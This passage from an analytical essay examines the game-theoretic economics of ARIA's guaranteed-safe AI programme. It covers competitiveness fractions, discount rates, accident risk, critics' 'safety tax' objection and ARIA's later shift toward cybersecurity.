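| Reality after success | 10 | 20% | 68% | 59% | Stag hunt |
| Limit of the goals | 15 | 5% | 49% | 46% | Prisoner's dilemma |

Setting the early profit to zero doesn't change the game in any row, though the 13-year case is very close to the boundary. Duration makes a much bigger difference. At a competitiveness fraction of 3 per cent, shortening the restriction from 30 years to 13 turns a deadlock into a stag hunt. If the restriction stays at 30 years, doubling the fraction to 6 per cent still leaves a deadlock, and a stag hunt would require a fraction of 37 per cent. The combination in the last row, 5 per cent and 15 years, falls just short of a stag hunt.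 At 5 per cent, the restriction has to end within about 14 years.

The thesis gives the fraction for a successful programme as 20 per cent in its description of the chart, 16.9 per cent in the appendix and 16.6 per cent in a caption. Choosing one figure over another changes α by less than 2 percentage points. The description also gives ranges such as "27 - 50%" for the prisoner's dilemma. These are close to the limits for α, and can't be ranges for α₀ because Dalrymple places 6 and 20 per cent in the stag hunt.

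Early profit matters more when a developer is unsure what its rival will choose. With the payoffs for a successful programme, guaranteed-safe AI is the better choice only if the developer thinks the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to choose it too. If guaranteed-safe AI earned nothing for the ten years, that threshold would be 70 per cent. An economic demonstration could therefore make an agreement easier to reach without changing the structure of the game.

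It also matters more to an impatient developer. At a discount rate of 10 per cent instead of 5.33, a ten-year restriction with a fraction of 16.9 per cent gives an α of 49 per cent, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A fraction of 20 per cent is just enough for a stag hunt. If the restriction never ended, α would equal α₀, so guaranteed-safe AI would have to earn about half of what mainstream AI earns for the game to be a stag hunt.

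The 50 per cent accident risk also has a large effect. Dalrymple chose it to represent minimal confidence about the outcome, and did not estimate it from data. At his usual discount rate, a developer that puts the risk below about 34 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, which he also considers for the distant future, this threshold falls to about 9 per cent. A company that expects other people to suffer most of the damage would behave as though the risk were lower than it is.

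### Correcting for conventional methods

The model compares guaranteed-safe AI with mainstream AI and leaves out MIP, MPC and the rest of conventional control. Developers and their customers can use these methods on either path. Suppose that in some set of industries mainstream AI is worth 100, guaranteed-safe AI 20 and conventional methods 15. Guaranteed-safe AI seems to keep 20 per cent of the value. But 15 of its 20 would be available without it, and so would 15 of mainstream AI's 100. The corrected fraction is

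(20 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 5/85,

or about 6 per cent. To reach Dalrymple's goal of 5 per cent on this measure, guaranteed-safe AI would have to be worth at least 19.25. If it were worth 16, the fraction would be 1.2 per cent, and if it were worth less than 15, buyers would do better with conventional methods.

Dalrymple describes the fraction as a share of unconstrained AI's net profit, which could already exclude what conventional methods would earn. However, the programme's applications were to be compared with existing operations. Estimating the fraction from such comparisons would count gains available from conventional methods as gains from AI.

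Whether to use the corrected fraction in the game depends on what an accident destroys. If an accident ends the profits from AI but conventional methods keep working, the 15 per cent from those methods is present in every outcome and should be subtracted from every payoff. If an accident destroys the whole economy, that 15 per cent is lost too, and 20 per cent is the right figure for the guaranteed-safe path. But a developer who gave up advanced AI altogether would still have 15 per cent. In both cases, guaranteed-safe AI adds only 2 to 2.4 percentage points to α over a ten-year restriction.

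At Dalrymple's discount rate, the correction leaves the game a stag hunt, because the value that arrives after ten years is enough to make it one. However, a developer would need to be about 65 per cent confident in its rival instead of 55 per cent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the correction lowers the fraction from 20 to 6 per cent, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

### Would 5 per cent tempt anyone?

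Critics of the thesis call its goal a "95% safety tax". They doubt that a developer would give up 95 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI for safety, and suspect that the plan would need worldwide enforcement to stop others from relaxing the rules.

One answer is that the developer gives up 95 per cent of the value only while the restriction lasts. If it earns 5 per cent of the value for ten years and all of it afterwards, it keeps 62 per cent of the discounted total. The mainstream path is also less attractive than its full value suggests, because in the model it has a 50 per cent chance of ending in an accident that leaves nothing for anyone. If both developers take that path, each has an expected payoff of 0.28.

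These answers work for a developer that accepts the assumed accident risk and expects the restriction to end on time. Enforcement is still needed, because if the rival chooses mainstream AI, the developer that chose guaranteed-safe AI gets 0.08 instead of the 0.28 it would have got by racing. The real contest also has more than two participants. If ten developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all ten would keep to it would be 35 per cent.

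Dalrymple wanted ARIA's open-source tools to let rivals verify certificates from one another's AI systems, as proof that each was following internationally agreed rules. This could be enough in a stag hunt, where a developer that knows its rival is complying has no reason to cheat, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement also needs penalties. The critics' worry about enforcement is therefore most serious for developers who are impatient or who think accidents are unlikely.

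The critics are also right that 5 per cent is a financially demanding target. If unconstrained AI were worth £100bn a year, an illustrative figure, 5 per cent would be £5bn. Reaching that would take about 17 applications, each adding £300m a year over conventional methods. A successful demonstration on one power grid could show that such applications exist, but developers would still have to judge how many more there were.

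Some critics object to the whole plan because they think less safe AI systems, not human researchers, will probably build the very safe ones. Supporters reply that the plan already lets weaker AI systems do much of the work, and that people would still need proofs to know whether the result was safe. ARIA's own forecasts soon moved partway towards the critics' view.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. Dalrymple said he would probably have selected no team, because frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18m for this work to its tools for modelling and proof.

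In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and supply chains, and made cybersecurity its main focus. First-phase projects could finish as scheduled. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA had originally planned to show that developers could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers instead of general-purpose chat services. Showing this is less useful if people can get powerful AI without a gatekeeper.

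Ammann adds that international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely to form in time. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with secure software, where ARIA expected feedback to come much faster than in physical industries.

Neither reason is a result about the value of verified controllers. ARIA did not report that a verified controller had performed worse than MPC, that an operator had rejected one despite its proof, or that one had succeeded. Ammann's thesis keeps the original estimate of the yearly benefits but gives no new measurement to support it.

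Faster progress could raise or lower the competitiveness fraction. If mainstream AI's value doubled from 100 to 200 while the other figures stayed the same, the corrected fraction would fall from 6 to 3 per cent. If AI also made proofs so much easier to produce that guaranteed-safe systems gained 10 over conventional methods instead of 5, the fraction would be about 5 per cent. The restriction might also be shorter if AI sped up the work on defences.

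The loss of hope for a consensus affects developers' confidence in one another but does not change the value of a controller. Under the thesis's payoffs, a developer that thinks its rival is only 50 per cent likely to choose guaranteed-safe AI should choose mainstream AI. ARIA would therefore have had good reason to change course even if all its economic estimates were correct.

The work on cybersecurity may produce clear results sooner, since verified software has already done well against attackers. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But such a success would show how verified code compares with ordinary code, not whether a learned controller with a proof is worth more to a grid operator than a good MPC controller.

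ARIA originally aimed to have a system in practical use by 2028. Such a system might have answered that question. Ammann has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027, but the programme is due to end that December, which would leave an operator little time to test a controller and decide whether to keep it.
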